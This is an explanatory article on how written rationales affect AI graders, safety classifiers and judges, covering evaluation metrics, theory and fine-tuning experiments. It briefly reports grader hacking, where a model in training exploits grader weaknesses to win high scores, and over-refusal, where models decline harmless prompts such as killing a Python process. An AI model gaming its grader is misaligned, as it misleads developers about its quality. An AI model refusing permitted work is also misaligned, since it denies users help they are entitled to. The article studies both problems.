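# When natural-language rationales make AI graders and classifiers worse

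## How explanations enter a grader

A grader is a machine-learning model that evaluates text and outputs a verdict, which can be a score, a label or a preference. Many graders are classifiers, which sort items into fixed categories such as safe and unsafe. Others are judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to grade. A rationale, or explanation, is free text that gives reasons for a verdict, whether a person or a model wrote it.

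Rationales improve a grader's verdicts on some tasks. Designers have long expected this, much as having to justify a mark might make a teacher mark more carefully. On other tasks, a grader does worse with rationales, or its average performance improves but it fails at the strict settings that a safety filter needs. The effect depends largely on where the rationale enters the grader.

### What graders are for

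The simplest use of a grader is evaluation. A developer runs a model on a few thousand questions and needs to know how many of its answers are good, but there are too many for people to read. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, describes a judge that compares each answer with a reference answer (an official or ideal answer supplied with the question) and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the guide's sample instruction, the judge gives 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a roughly similar meaning and 0 for anything else. OpenAI is retiring the product, but Microsoft offers a similar score grader and another that sorts text into preset categories.

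Graders also filter what passes between users and models. An older safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it never receives the written safety policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. The newer model, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes both a policy and a text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches, so OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to decide which content the reasoning model should review.

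In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training uses those scores as rewards to push the model towards answers that score well. The model may then learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, which OpenAI calls grader hacking. When this happens, the grader gives high scores to answers that human experts rate poorly. Grading errors during training affect the resulting model, not just a reported result as they would in an evaluation.

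### One prompt and four places for a rationale

The prompt "How do I kill a process that will not stop on my server?" is harmless, because a process is a running program and "kill" is the ordinary technical word for stopping one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts like this one, which share vocabulary with dangerous prompts, and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, the counterpart of "kill a Python process" is "kill a person". The paper attributes models' refusals of the safe prompts to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

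Two short texts can accompany the server question. One is a misleading rationale, "it asks about killing", which is true of the wording but useless as a reason to block the prompt. The other is a clear definition, "unsafe if it seeks help to injure a person". Misleading rationales do occur in practice. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how models learn to refuse, includes a sample reply that declines to answer "How can I kill a Python process?" and gives as its reason that one should terminate processes responsibly.

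Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, noted that "explanation" has no consistent definition in machine learning, and used it to mean an answer to why an item has its label. They sorted the uses of explanations into targets (what a model learns to output), inputs (what it receives) and priors (constraints on which model is chosen in training). For graders, it helps to divide them slightly differently, into the training target, the material supplied with the item, the text the grader writes for itself, and the grading criteria.

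In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) formally describe how rationales change the training target. Label-only training adjusts the model to make a label *y* more probable given an input *x*. Training with rationales adds a text *r* before the label and makes *r* followed by *y* more probable. For the server question, the label-only target is the single word "safe". With a rationale based on the crisp definition, the target might be "stopping a program injures nobody; safe". If an annotator has wrongly marked the prompt unsafe, the target becomes "it asks about killing; unsafe", and training reinforces the bad reason along with the wrong label.

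The explanation also makes up most of the text the model is trained to predict. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), adding a one-sentence reason to a safety classifier's output raised the average number of tokens the model had to predict per example from 2 to 37. The model gave its verdict before the reason, so the reason could affect the verdict only through training. A larger model wrote these reasons after seeing the human label, which makes them hindsight rationales. A writer who has to justify a given label may have to rely on weak evidence. In the server question, for example, little supports the label "unsafe" except the word "kill".

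**Material supplied with the item.** A prompt may contain demonstrations, which are solved examples for the grader to imitate, and each can include a rationale. If the server question appears as a demonstration with the rationale "it asks about killing; unsafe", the grader may apply the same reasoning to the next prompt, which is about killing weeds in a garden. A demonstration that applies the definition teaches the grader to apply it too. Someone else's rationale can also appear directly beside the item under review. Hase and Bansal warn that human explanations tend to reveal the label, so a grader may appear to improve when it has only copied the answer from the explanation. "It asks about killing" also reveals a label, and the grader could copy it even though it is wrong.

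**Text the grader writes before its verdict.** A language model produces text piece by piece, and everything it has already written influences what follows. If a grader gives its rationale first and writes "the user asks about killing", its verdict depends partly on that sentence. Writing "the target is a program, and a program is not a person" would push the verdict the other way. This happened in *Think Before Refusal* (2025), where a small Llama 2 model that had learned to reply directly refused to explain how to kill a Python process, while a version that had learned to write a short reflection first classed the query as a programming matter and answered it. This single prompt shows that the effect can happen, but not how often.

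In a label-first format, the grader gives its verdict before its rationale, so the rationale can't influence the verdict, for better or worse. The order is easy to overlook. The response format for OpenAI's score grader includes a field for reasoning steps, meant to give the judge room to reason, but lists it after the score. If a judge fills in the fields in that order, the steps can't affect the score.

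**The grading criteria.** Explanations can be part of the criteria, which are written before the grader sees any item. A rubric sets out explicit criteria with defined score levels or yes/no conditions, while a constitution, as used in Constitutional AI, lists general principles in natural language. Under the crisp definition, the grader only has to decide whether the server question seeks help to injure a person, which it doesn't. Criteria can also include the misleading rationale, for example "treat requests about killing as dangerous, because they may lead to violence". Because the criteria apply to every item, a bad reason in them can affect more grades than one attached to a single item.

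### Measures of a good grader

Whether a rationale has helped can depend on how one scores the grader. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 prompts, 100 of which human judges labelled unsafe. It flags 80 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe ones. Its accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human labels, is 93.5%, but a classifier that always answered "safe" would reach 90%. Alderete and colleagues point out that always answering "safe" earns 92.7% on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. They instead report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts let through. On that measure, always answering "safe" gets 50%, and the classifier in the example gets 87.5%.

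Cohen's kappa applies a similar correction to the agreement between two raters, who may be two people or a person and a grader. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical analysis of such statistics, gives the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

where p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree and p_c the share on which they would agree by chance. In the example p_o is 0.935. The classifier uses "unsafe" for 12.5% of the prompts and the human labellers for 10%, so p_c = 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.80, and kappa comes to 0.135 / 0.20, or about 0.68. The constant "safe" earns zero.

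Raw agreement and kappa can rank two cases in opposite orders. When Röttger and colleagues had annotators sort models' replies into refusals and compliance, the annotators agreed on 96.4% of one Llama 2 model's replies and 97.6% of a Mistral model's. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.93 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for Mistral, probably because the Mistral model refused less, so annotators would have agreed more often by chance.

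Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so raters who disagree a quarter as much as chance predicts have an alpha of 0.75. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On a five-point scale, it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Researchers often report the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores, which ignores a constant offset. If people give three answers 5, 6 and 7 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the two never agree. The intraclass correlation compares the variation among ratings of the same item with the variation across all ratings. In this example, its consistency form is also 1 because it ignores the offset, while its absolute-agreement form counts the offset and is one third. According to Liljequist,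 Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic bias.

A classifier usually bases its label on a score, such as the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe", and flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so a value of 0.9 means the unsafe prompt scores higher in nine out of ten such pairs.

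A filter in service needs a threshold, though, and that threshold is its operating point. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, observe that a filter that wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries may drive users away. They therefore measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set the threshold so that the filter flags at most 1% of the safe items, then count the share of unsafe items it still catches. If 55 of the 100 unsafe prompts clear that threshold, recall is 55%. With 900 safe prompts, 1% allows nine false alarms. If ten harmless prompts, including the server question, all score 0.99, the threshold has to go above 0.99, and every unsafe prompt that scores 0.98 gets through. ROC-AUC would barely change, because those ten prompts are in only about 1% of the pairs.

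Calibration error measures the gap between a grader's confidence and its success. Zhu and colleagues sort predictions by confidence into ten bins and compute

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

with |B_m| the number of predictions in bin m, N the total, and acc and conf the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If 200 of 1,000 verdicts carry a confidence of 0.95 and only 160 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.15 and adds 0.03 to the total. "Confidence" itself can mean different things. Chegini and colleagues mostly take it from the probability of the label word, whereas Zhu and colleagues draw ten answers from the model and use the share that went to the most frequent one, so calibration figures from the two methods are not directly comparable.

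### Why people expected rationales to help

Early work used rationales to give a learning algorithm more information than a label provides. A film review has hundreds of words but only one label, positive or negative, and the algorithm must work out which words justify it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without that phrase and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and for most annotators highlighting only about doubled the time per review. Because these rationales were excerpts from the review, they could direct the algorithm to the wrong words but, unlike free prose,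 could not introduce a claim that the review did not contain.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduced free-form written explanations on a large scale. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Models had been relying on shallow cues, and one that saw only the second sentence still chose the right label 67% of the time. Camburu and colleagues hoped that explanations would teach models more robust reasoning. Annotators saw the correct label for each pair of sentences and wrote a reason for it. For a pair describing an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed, the explanation was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

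When the model gave its label first, adding explanations barely changed accuracy (83.96%, against 84.01% without them). When the model wrote an explanation and a second network chose the label from that text alone, accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 81.7%. The loss came from the model's explanations, since the second network chose the correct label 96.8% of the time when given human ones. Camburu and colleagues considered the drop acceptable because, by their own check, the explanations were correct much more often in this arrangement. Three years later, Hase and Bansal reviewed the studies that had used natural-language explanations as training targets and found none in which the explanations had improved performance on the task.

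Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) raised expectations again with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Without training any model, they put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with the intermediate steps written out between question and answer. The largest models more than doubled their scores on a set of school mathematics problems. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with examples that left the steps out. On problems that take a single step, the change was tiny or negative even for large models.

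Wei and colleagues also tried placing the reasoning after the answer and, separately, replacing it with a row of dots. Both did about as well as no reasoning. The gain therefore depended on writing real steps before the answer, on a problem that requires them. The server question requires hardly any, because a grader only has to recognise what "kill" means next to "process" to reach a verdict.

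## What theory predicts about rationales and verdicts

Four arguments from information theory, probability and machine learning theory predict when a rationale will help or hurt a grader. Each rests on assumptions that hold for only some graders.

### A rationale adds no information about the item

Suppose a judge reads an item *x* and writes a rationale *r*. The rationale comes from the item, the judge's training and random choices during text generation, so the item's true label *y* can influence *r* only through *x*. By the data processing inequality, no computation on *x* can increase its mutual information with *y*, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A judge with unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing by writing a rationale.

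Real graders have limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. Their example is an encrypted message. Anyone with enough computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label. A reader who can't break the code can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information for that reader.

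A small marking task shows the same effect. A student answers "true" or "false", the reference answer is "true" or "false", all four combinations are equally common, and the mark is "correct" if the two match. Together the two answers determine the mark, so they carry one bit of information about it. Suppose a grader can only add up separate points for each answer. Whether the student answers "true" or "false", the mark is "correct" half the time, so the grader's best estimate is 50% for every item and its usable information is zero. If the words "the answers match" or "the answers differ" come first, the same grader can use the full bit. A grader that can compare the two answers directly could already use that bit, so it gains nothing from the added words.

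Language models have a limit of this kind because they do a fixed amount of computation before writing each piece of text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without written steps, a simplified model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can. The written steps store intermediate results. Rationales should therefore help most when a verdict takes many steps that depend on one another, as in checking a long calculation.

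Writing a rationale can also connect facts that a model learned separately. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages about France name Paris and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages cover both. The paper proves that if a model has seen only neighbouring variables in a chain together, reasoning through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate of the relationship between the two ends than estimating it directly. In the proof, the direct estimate is a uniform guess, so if there are two possible outcomes and the true probability is 0.9, the direct estimate is 0.5, while a chain that preserves half of the relationship gives 0.7. In experiments with small language models trained on artificial data, intermediate steps helped only if the training data had this local structure.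 A safety grader might benefit in the same way if it knew a medicine's active ingredient from one text and the danger of that ingredient to children from another.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested the prediction about multi-step problems on three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. It added 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests that mostly require recall. Kurtulush had also predicted that reasoning might lower scores on these easier tests, but it didn't. The only clear drop was 28.7 points, for the smallest model on a programming test where the other two improved.

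These tests measured question answering, not grading, and were sorted only roughly by the computation they need. When a separate model classified individual questions, its agreement with Kurtulush's classification had a kappa of only 0.29. The results support a large gain on multi-step problems and almost none elsewhere, but they give no reason to expect harm. To cause harm, a rationale has to introduce errors of its own. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) models this as a trade-off in which each extra step removes some of the remaining error but adds noise, so beyond a certain length more reasoning makes the answer worse.

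### Rationales from outside the grader

The information argument doesn't apply to a rationale that the grader didn't write. A doctor who explains a diagnosis may mention a fact about the disease that the grader never learned, and a larger model can do the same for a smaller one.

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task around missing information of this kind. Each item was a list of 20 integers, and the label depended on which of two particular integers appeared more often. Code numbers at the start of the list determined which two to compare, and the explanation gave the code's meaning. With 5,000 training lists and no explanations, a classifier stayed below 65% accuracy. A classifier that could look up the explanations of earlier lists exceeded 98%. Without explanations, accuracy reached only 87% even with 50,000 lists.

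The same method produced no statistically significant gain on three existing datasets with human explanations, including e-SNLI. Hase and Bansal suspect that these datasets fail at least one of six conditions. The most basic is that the explanation must help the model infer something better than it could from the item alone. The explanation must also be relevant to other items, the model must be able to find it through some easily computed feature, and the classifier must be able to interpret it. The last two conditions are that the classifier and the component that looks up explanations must each work reasonably well before the other starts training.

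The classifier had trouble interpreting explanations. In one version of the task, the explanation gave only the two integers that mattered, which a person would find clearer. But the classifier treated them as two more numbers at the end of the list, never learned to count them, and stayed at around 75% accuracy.

An outside rationale may also help just by revealing the label. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating rationales, tries to correct for this problem, which is known as label leakage. But leakage doesn't explain every gain. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), general statements of knowledge that did not give away the answer still improved predictions when used as rationales. Human readers in the same study found that crowdworkers' rationales added background knowledge more often than generated ones did.

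Explanations can also carry information about which model to choose. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* treats an explanation as a restriction on how a model may behave, such as which features may affect its output. This rules out some candidate models, so choosing well among the rest takes fewer labelled examples. Annotators provided roughly this kind of information when they highlighted phrases in film reviews for Zaidan and colleagues.

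### One rationale hides the alternatives

The prompt "How do I kill him without waking the guards?" could be about a person or a character in a video game. A grader that writes its rationale first might settle on either reading. Its full verdict is an average over all the rationales it could write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one:

p(y|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) p(y|x, r)

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the grader writes that the user wants to kill a person. If it does, it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95. Otherwise, it writes that the user is playing a game and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.10. The average over the two rationales is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. But a grader usually writes only one rationale, so it reports 0.95 or 0.10 instead of the average.

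If the average is correct, 61% of such prompts are unsafe. A grader that used the average would call them all unsafe and be right 61% of the time. A grader that samples one rationale calls 60% of them unsafe, more or less at random, and is right in 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.39 = 52% of cases, although its average confidence in its verdicts is 93%. A filter that flags scores above 0.9 would flag this prompt in six runs out of ten, even though the average score is only 0.61. Always choosing the most likely rationale would give the same score every time, but that score would be 0.95.

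The argument predicts overconfident scores, verdicts that change between runs, and poor performance at strict operating points, all of which should be worst for ambiguous items. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, did find narrower spreads of scores after reasoning, which they attribute to the judge committing to one line of reasoning.

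Sampling more rationales and averaging their scores gives a better estimate of the overall average. In the example, the score from a single run is typically off from 0.61 by about 0.42, while the mean of ten runs is off by about 0.13. Hase and Bansal used the same formula for explanations that their model retrieved. They summed over a handful of the best matches, assuming that these account for most of the probability.

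A majority vote takes less computation, but it can give a different verdict. If the two rationales led to "unsafe" with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.05, the average would be 0.35, which means "safe", while a vote over many runs would favour "unsafe" by 60 to 40. Votes are also a limited measure of confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that the consistency of repeated verdicts was best calibrated at about ten runs for most models, and that further runs tended to make it overconfident.

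Averaging over rationales also does not correct a mistake that the grader makes in most of them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that repeated samples from one model share errors, so a wrong answer can win the vote. On competition mathematics, a model that scored its own twelve candidate solutions gained essentially nothing over a majority vote, whereas a panel of three independently trained models achieved all of the available improvement.

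The formula also does not determine how a grader that writes a rationale first compares with one that answers at once. It is an identity within a single probability distribution, and a model that answers directly may follow a different distribution. In the chains that Prystawski and colleagues studied, the direct estimate was worse than the average over intermediate steps. A verdict based on a single sampled rationale should be worse than an average over many, but it could still be better than a direct verdict if the direct verdict is poor enough.

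### Rationales written by someone who knew the label

Collecting rationales is expensive, so developers often have a model write hindsight rationales. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the resulting mismatch. The model that writes the training rationales sees both the question Q and the answer A, so each rationale R comes from P(R | Q, A), but the trained model has to write from P(R | Q), without the answer.

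For a rationale-first grader, this means that every training rationale supports the correct label. The grader learns to follow the rationale and has no reason to learn when one is wrong. In use, it writes its own rationales. If 70% of them support the correct side and it always follows them, it is right about 70% of the time, even if it could have classified 80% of the items correctly without writing anything. Departing from its rationales at random would lower its accuracy further. If it followed them only 90% of the time, it would be right in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases. To do better than 70%, it would have to check its rationales against the items and identify the wrong ones.

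Sampling alone can make a grader pick the correct side less often in prose than in a label. Suppose a grader gives one side a probability of 0.8 on every item, and that side is correct 80% of the time. If its label is always the likelier side, it is right 80% of the time. If it samples the opening words of its rationale with the same odds, it argues for the less likely side 20% of the time, and the share of rationales on the correct side falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

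Some evidence supports the assumption that verdicts follow rationales. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's final accuracy was 40% lower on average when its first reasoning step was wrong. Harder questions could cause both the wrong first step and the wrong final answer, but the gap was still 33% on the easiest group of questions.

Learning theory helps to explain why rationales can be so valuable in some training sets and harmful in others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, study a learner that sees labels and written reasoning in training but is tested only on labels. For a finite set H of candidate models, the following number of examples is enough to bring the error below ε with probability 1 − δ:

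m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I

With rationales, I measures how easily the written reasoning exposes a bad candidate. With labels alone, the error rate ε takes the place of I. For 1,000 candidates, a target error of 5% and 95% certainty, labels alone require 199 examples, because a candidate with an error rate just above 5% agrees with the correct labels on almost every item. If every bad candidate matches the correct label and reasoning together on at most half of the items, I is ln 2, and 15 examples are enough. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) adds that, for model classes of limited complexity, the number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the reasoning.

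In this setting, rationales are guaranteed not to hurt as long as some candidate can produce every label and every rationale from the item alone. Hindsight rationales violate this condition whenever the item leaves the label uncertain. Two patients may have nearly identical medical records, but only one later develops dementia. Their hindsight rationales would support opposite conclusions, and a model couldn't determine from the records which one to write. Altabaa and colleagues give an extreme example in which some candidate gets every label right but no candidate can reproduce any of the rationales. Training on labels alone would then work, but training on both labels and rationales gives no guarantee, because every candidate looks equally bad.

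The writer of a hindsight rationale can't simply ignore the label. Peng and colleagues measured a model's dependence on a visible answer by comparing how certain it was of each next word with and without that answer. When they told the model to hide the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but the model's word choices depended more on the answer. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. Asking for an abstract outline before the full reasoning reduced this dependence. Models trained on reasoning produced by a version of this method scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on the answer-hiding reasoning.

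Hindsight can still be useful where finding a solution is much harder than explaining one. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) starts from that premise. It extracts the idea behind a known solution, then checks whether the model can solve the problem when given that idea. It also acknowledges that ideas found in hindsight may not be suitable for a model to predict in advance. For a grader with two labels, the check would be weak, because any rationale that gives away the label would pass.

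The hindsight argument predicts the most harm on uncertain items when the rationale comes first. It predicts little or no harm when the label comes first, because the grader then decides before its own rationale can mislead it. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about dementia prediction and reports that moving the label ahead of the same rationales restored performance.

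### A short verdict in a long text

Training usually gives every token, or piece of text, the same weight. *VCORE* (2025), which proposes an alternative, writes the standard loss for one example as

L = −(1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where n is the number of tokens in the output and y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. If a verdict takes one token and its rationale 60, the verdict has 1/61 of the weight, or about 1.6%. In label-only training it has all of it.

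Suppose the grader is guessing between two labels, so the verdict has a loss of 0.69, and each rationale token has a loss of 0.5. Making every verdict perfect would lower the average loss from 0.503 to 0.492. Cutting the loss on each rationale token by about 2% would have the same effect. Training could therefore make the model better at predicting the wording of rationales while hardly improving its verdicts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) raises this concern about safety labels and addresses it by averaging the loss separately over the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) also separates reasoning from answers when training models that process images and text.

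However, a verdict can contribute more of the training signal than its share of the tokens suggests. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that most tokens in long reasoning texts become easy to predict, and that a minority with high loss provides the main signal. If the 60 rationale tokens in the example fell to a loss of 0.05 each while the verdict stayed at 0.69, the verdict would account for 19% of the total loss. The argument also assumes that the two goals compete. A model that learns to write "the target is a program" may be learning the distinction it needs for its verdict, in which case the loss on the rationale helps the verdict too.

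Changing the order of the output can help separate this argument from the one about hindsight. A label-first format has the same 61 tokens and gives the verdict the same 1/61 of the weight, so a shortage of training signal should hurt it just as much. The recovery that Su and colleagues saw with the label first is therefore evidence against loss share as the main cause in their experiments. Reweighting the loss should fix a shortage of signal, but a rationale-first grader trained on hindsight rationales would still have to rely on a rationale it wrote without knowing the label.

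## Training experiments with and without rationales

To test a rationale's effect directly, researchers can fine-tune (further train) two copies of a model on the same items, one on labels alone and one on labels with rationales, and compare their verdicts on new items. Early work on training with rationales was encouraging. Hsieh and colleagues (2023), whose work Alderete and colleagues review, had a large model write rationales and trained a 770-million-parameter model on them, a method known as distilling step-by-step. The smaller model outperformed a 540-billion-parameter model that had only a few demonstrations in its prompt. But it learned labels and rationales as separate tasks and gave only labels at test time, so it could not be misled by a bad rationale of its own.

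Many later developers instead used the rationale-first format, which Zhu and colleagues describe as becoming the default for training small models. A wrong rationale can also do the most damage in this format.

### Eighteen tasks with the rationale first

Zhu and colleagues tested rationale-first training on 18 datasets, covering school mathematics, science questions, sentiment, news topics, paraphrase and other language tasks. For each dataset, GPT-3.5 answered the training questions step by step, and the researchers kept only rationales that reached the correct answer, until they had 20,000 examples. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without the rationales. Because the filter left only rationales that supported the correct label, they resembled hindsight rationales, although GPT-3.5 wrote them without seeing the labels.

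Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. They raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets, and also raised it on two sets of science questions. The losses were much smaller than these gains. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and by 0.2 points on a set of product reviews. The loss on QQP shrank to 4.7 points after a search for better learning rates and training lengths, so unsuitable settings may explain about half of the original loss. The search covered three datasets, and the direction of the effect stayed the same on all of them.

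This fits the theory that written steps help most when a verdict depends on several intermediate results. The model's mistakes suggest a different explanation for the losses. Zhu and colleagues collected 100 items that the label-only model got right and the rationale-first model got wrong. The rationale was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18 and just restated the problem in 23, while the answer contradicted the rationale in only two. For example, given a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference, the model wrote about the company's decisions and chose "business", although the correct topic was science and technology. The rationale picked out a true but unhelpful feature of the text, as "it asks about killing" does for the server question.

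At test time, Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the most frequent one. Accuracy still fell on 11 tasks, so a single unlucky rationale can't explain all of the decline. On those tasks, the model must have written misleading rationales often enough to change the most frequent answer from right to wrong.

A further experiment replaced each rationale with meaningless placeholder tokens, about as many as the average rationale contained. On the three datasets tested, accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level, so the harm came from the content of the rationales and not from their length alone. The experiment is weaker evidence against the argument about loss share. A model soon learns to predict a fixed sequence of placeholders, which then takes little training signal away from the verdict, whereas real prose stays hard to predict.

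### Predicting the gain from the difficulty of the task

Zhu and colleagues also tried to predict which tasks would benefit. Their first formula uses *L*, the average length of the rationales that the original LLaMA-2 model writes for a task:

gain = 0.0029 × L − 0.5567

The gain is a change in accuracy, so a gain of 0.10 means ten percentage points. It is zero when the length L is 0.5567 / 0.0029, or about 192. The formula predicts a loss of 12 points at a length of 150 and a gain of 31 points at 300.

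The paper doesn't give the unit for the threshold of 192, which may not be in tokens. For Winogrande, a test of what a missing word refers to, it lists an average rationale length of 233 in one place and 32 in another. The first figure could be in characters and the second in words, in which case the threshold would be a rationale of roughly 30 words. The correlation between length and gain also depended on which model wrote the rationales. It was 0.71 for LLaMA-2's rationales and practically zero for GPT-3.5's.

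The second formula uses *A*, the accuracy that the model reaches with label-only training. The paper prints it as gain = 0.8031 × A + 0.6730, which can't be right. A task with 90% accuracy would gain about 140 percentage points. In the accompanying figure, the gain grows as label-only accuracy falls, so the slope should be negative:

gain = 0.6730 − 0.8031 × A

With this correction, the gain is zero at an accuracy of about 84%. A task at 95% would lose 9 points, and a task at 20% would gain 51, which is close to the measured gain on GSM8K, one of the mathematics datasets.

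The correlation here is much stronger, at 0.93, but part of it arises because the gain is the accuracy with rationales minus A, which puts A on both sides of the formula. If rationale training produced the same accuracy on every task, the slope would be exactly −1, and the fitted slope isn't far from that. The predicted gains imply 71% accuracy with rationales on a task where labels alone give 20%, and 86% on a task where labels alone give 95%. A developer whose label-only classifier already does well has little to gain from a rationale-first version and could lose accuracy.

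Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, improved on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average calibration error was 0.506 after label-only training and 0.059 after rationale training. Across tasks, the improvement in calibration error was about 0.75 times the gain in accuracy, plus 0.046. By this relationship, a task could lose up to six points of accuracy before its calibration got worse. However, Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by averaging over ten rationales, so their results wouldn't show the overconfidence that theory predicts when a grader writes only one.

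### Dementia prediction

Su and colleagues studied a single task in much more detail. The model predicts from a person's health record whether a dementia diagnosis will follow within five years. The dataset covers 42,566 people, 8,802 of whom received a diagnosis in that window. Each record lists past diagnoses, test results and lifestyle factors, with the person's age at each, and averages about 18 entries. GPT-5.4 wrote hindsight rationales for training, meaning that it saw both the record and the outcome before writing them.

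Su and colleagues compared three formats: the label alone, a paragraph of reasoning followed by the label, and three numbered steps followed by the label. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each format with three sizes of training set and four learning rates, for a total of 72 training runs. They then tested each trained model on the same 853 records with seven sampling methods, which gave 504 configurations.

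Mean ROC-AUC was 0.734 for label-only training, 0.604 for training with paragraph rationales and 0.592 for training with step-by-step rationales. Label-only training ranked a person who went on to develop dementia above one who didn't in about 73 of 100 pairs, compared with about 60 for training with rationales. The best label-only configuration reached 0.849 and the best rationale configuration 0.698. Increasing the training set from about 1,500 to 15,300 examples widened the gap. The label-only average rose from 0.707 to 0.771, while the paragraph average rose by 0.030 and the step-by-step average did not improve significantly. Qwen3-8B, a model designed for reasoning, did better than the other model with labels alone but worse with rationales.

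The rationales appear to have been medically sound. A clinical expert rated a sample of them for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and faithfulness to the record, with averages between 7.00 and 8.67, and found no invented evidence. These ratings are one person's judgement of medical soundness, and a sound rationale can still be a poor guide to the label. High blood pressure and smoking are reasonable to mention when explaining a case of dementia, but many people with both never develop it.

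The best models' errors show this. The best rationale model produced 86 false alarms (a rate of about 13%), against 26 (4%) for the best label-only model. It also missed more cases, 112 against 98. Only the label-only model correctly classified 77 people who had no later dementia diagnosis. For these people, the rationale model had treated weak cognitive scores, high body mass index, smoking or abnormal blood lipids as sufficient evidence. Only the label-only model was also correct about 42 people who did develop dementia. There, the rationale model had dismissed signs such as diabetes, depression and anaemia because the record contained no explicit dementia code. It had learned to write arguments that a doctor might find convincing without learning when they are right.

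A smaller test on cardiovascular disease gave a more mixed result. The label-only model again ranked patients better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.669 against 0.632 for the rationale model. But the default threshold was far too strict for the label-only model to be useful. It caught only about 5 of the 171 cases at that threshold, while the rationale model caught about 21.

### Rationales as demonstrations

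Su and colleagues then gave an untrained model a prompt with five fixed demonstrations, each containing a health record, a rationale in the same style and a probability. Mean ROC-AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.552 for a prompt without demonstrations and 0.563 for one that also had none but asked for reasoning.

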